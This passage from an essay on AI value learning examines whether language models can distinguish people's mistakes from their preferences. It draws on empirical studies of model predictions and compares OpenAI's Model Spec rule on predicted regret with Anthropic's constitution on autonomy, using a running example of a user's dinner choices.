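This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Writing is also behaviour, and a writer who systematically described her wants as mistakes and her mistakes as wants would produce a text that fits the opposite reading. When developers train a model on human text and let it act on what it learned, they assume that people are mostly right in what they write about themselves and each other. This is value loading by the definition this argument started from, which includes putting judgments into an AI by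 training, although it takes very little extra work.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from 2023, makes a related case about GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. Yudkowsky had once illustrated the complexity of human values with a genie who is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does something silly, such as throwing her out instead of carrying her to safety. The essay points out that GPT-4 would understand the wish. It also gives sensible, readable answers when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, so designers could use those answers as a standard. The essay puts GPT-4's accuracy close to that of an average human.

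It doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. Identifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it are separate problems, and only the first looks easier than researchers once expected. The comparison with an average human is also more reassuring for the burning building, where almost everyone agrees about the mother, than for the fridge. If ordinary people disagree about whether Dana's noodles are a lapse, a model that judges as well as an average person can report the disagreement or take a side, but it can't give a better answer than they can.

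### Predicting which gamble people take

Whether models understand people's mistakes is partly an empirical question. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 on two tasks from psychology. In one, a model predicted which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers compared the predictions with people's actual choices on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

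When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize times its probability. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
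| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

People's choices followed expected value only loosely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what humans had chosen. The researchers suggest that training text may be part of the reason, since editors remove mistakes from books and articles before publication.

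Most of the models predicted people's choices better than the expected-value rule, which scores only 0.48, so they had learned something about how people depart from it. A departure from expected value needn't be a mistake, since people may simply dislike risk. The experiment shows how well the models predict choices, but it can't show how well they tell errors from preferences, because nobody established which of these choices were errors.

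The other task comes closer to that question. A model saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked, as people had done in an earlier study of 47 such choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. This is partly because people, like the model, tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though their own choices often aren't rational by the same standard.

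GPT-4o was much better at judging a person as other people would than at predicting what that person would do. Armstrong had hoped that designers could extract the assumptions people use to interpret one another, and the correlation of 0.97 suggests that, for simple choices at least, ordinary training had given the model these assumptions. But the model had also learned people's mistaken assumption that others choose rationally. Someone who assumes this will conclude from Dana's year of takeaways that she likes takeaway, and an assistant that does the same would correct too little.

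Newer studies examine models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of how the models would judge a user. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced models answered more like humans on tasks about preferences, while the advanced large models often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. This pattern is encouraging for an assistant because it resembles the distinction between false beliefs, which nearly everyone agrees are errors, and tastes, which vary. But a model can give human-like answers about risk without being able to identify how much risk a particular investor wants to take.

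In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximized expected gains unless instructed otherwise. They were also easily influenced. When the researchers primed models with mild fear, the models never gambled, whereas frightened people only gamble less. If the tone of a conversation changed an assistant's view of sensible risk that much, the assistant might give an anxious investor advice based more on her mood than on her finances.

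### OpenAI's rule about predicted regret

Developers also write down how a model should treat people's choices, rather than relying only on what it has absorbed. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company evidently treats intent and values as parts of the same project. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it said the revision reflects an aim of its value alignment work, which is for models to understand human values and apply them in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human intent.

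In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished between aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The Spec draws on several of these. GPT (the document's current name for the model) should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. It should also consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. This second requirement appeals to something like the user's ideal preferences.

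In a Model Spec passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its own judgment for theirs. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat an expected change of heart as "a decision the user has already made."

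This rule settles much of Dana's case. If GPT predicts at seven that by breakfast she will wish she had cooked, it can remind her of the plan, but it should order the noodles if she still wants them. It also must not leave the vegetables off the morning list because it expects her to order noodles. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are making a mistake but letting them make it. He also reports new guidance that GPT should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. A year of takeaway orders would therefore be a reason to ask Dana about the vegetables, but not to cancel them.

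The rule mostly concerns who decides, so people with very different views about home cooking could accept it. But GPT still has to choose which considerations to raise. In OpenAI's other example, a user recognizes that a choice which "seems harder in the moment" better serves their deeper commitments. That example favours cooking. A model that learned from such examples might mention the plan every evening and never ask at breakfast whether she would be happier giving it up. If the reminder changed her mind one evening in five, it would change 73 dinners a year, even though she made the decision each time. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users can change, as Constantin notes, so she could probably tell GPT to stop reminding her.

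Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems open to this objection, since hardly anyone defends sending one. He also regrets that OpenAI cut guidance about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity as if it were a matter of style. He notes that the five values often conflict, so the outcome depends on how the model weighs them against each other.

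OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes a commitment that needs similar judgment. OpenAI intends to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." To do this, somebody has to distinguish an hour that benefits a user from one that doesn't. Nobody can make that distinction from a record of how long people stay, just as Armstrong's programmers couldn't tell from a log of clicks which posts were clickbait.

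OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and according to Constantin it is testing new training methods to teach the values. A written rule about Dana's dinner therefore shows what the company intends, but a model may not follow it in a conversation with a user.

### The constitution's rule about risks to oneself

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character than the Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision made the two documents more different. For judging people's long-term wellbeing, the constitution directs Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be good for someone, which encourages Claude to use the judgments it has absorbed from human writing.

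But the constitution also has a rule for unwise choices. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Since Claude can help someone plan a risky solo climb under this rule, it should also order noodles if Dana asks for them at seven, perhaps after mentioning the vegetables. GPT should do the same.

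The two documents might lead to different results when Dana has given no instruction and the shopping still has to be done. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT shouldn't act on its own theory of what she really wants, so it would probably ask. Claude has more room to decide that a friend who cared about her would buy a few vegetables that keep well. This spares Dana a question and may suit her better, but it depends more on Claude's idea of a good friend. If that idea is wrong, she would waste a little money on vegetables, but she could lose much more if the assistant were managing her savings.

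Both companies side with the person giving the instruction, so an assistant that strictly obeyed either rule would act just like Christiano's perfect copy of that person, which an error model was supposed to improve on. The companies avoid this by having the assistant speak up before acting, so it improves Dana's life only through what it tells her and when.

### A principal unlike most people

The judgments a model learns from human writing are roughly the common ones. Suppose 80 per cent of people who plan to cook and then order takeaway would call the takeaway a mistake, and an assistant assumes this of everyone. It would be right more often than many friends would be. But among a million such users, it would misread 200,000, all by treating the takeaway as a mistake when they don't consider it one.

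Human advisers make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ from one adviser to the next. A person whose sister nags her about vegetables may have a colleague who thinks healthy eating isn't worth the effort. People who all consult the same model lose some of that variety. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave many models standard questionnaires about rationality and found that they were more inclined to cooperate than people are, and that a society of models was more uniform than a human one.

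The people most at risk are those whose values others already find hard to take seriously. Many people thought the woman who refused dialysis had shallow reasons, and a model that judged them the same way would have tended to call her refusal a mistake. MacDonald reached a different conclusion because he studied her life in detail. Critics of patient preference predictors, which guess a patient's wishes from those of similar people, have the same worry.

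In the 2021 discussion, Wei Dai raised the case of a user who asks his AI to help him become more faithful to a religion, a cause or a morality. Dai worried that people would lock in values they might otherwise have come to doubt. Shah thought the AI should generally help, perhaps after warning the user about the risks. An assistant that applied the average opinion would help readily with some faiths and causes and reluctantly with others, depending on how people had written about them.

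Information about the individual reduces this problem. Dana can tell her assistant that she buys vegetables because she enjoys choosing them at the market, and that she gives most of them to a neighbour. The assistant could not have learned this from any amount of human writing, and it makes sense of both her daily choices. According to Newsroom America, the Spec's new section on context covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person intends and prefers.

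The assistant still has to decide whether to believe Dana. If she says, "I've stopped caring about cooking, I just like noodles," many listeners would think she was making excuses for giving up, and a model that learned from those listeners may think so too. It might then keep gently reminding her of a plan she has abandoned. OpenAI's rule against privately deciding what someone really wants also applies here, and it protects Dana from a common opinion about her choice.
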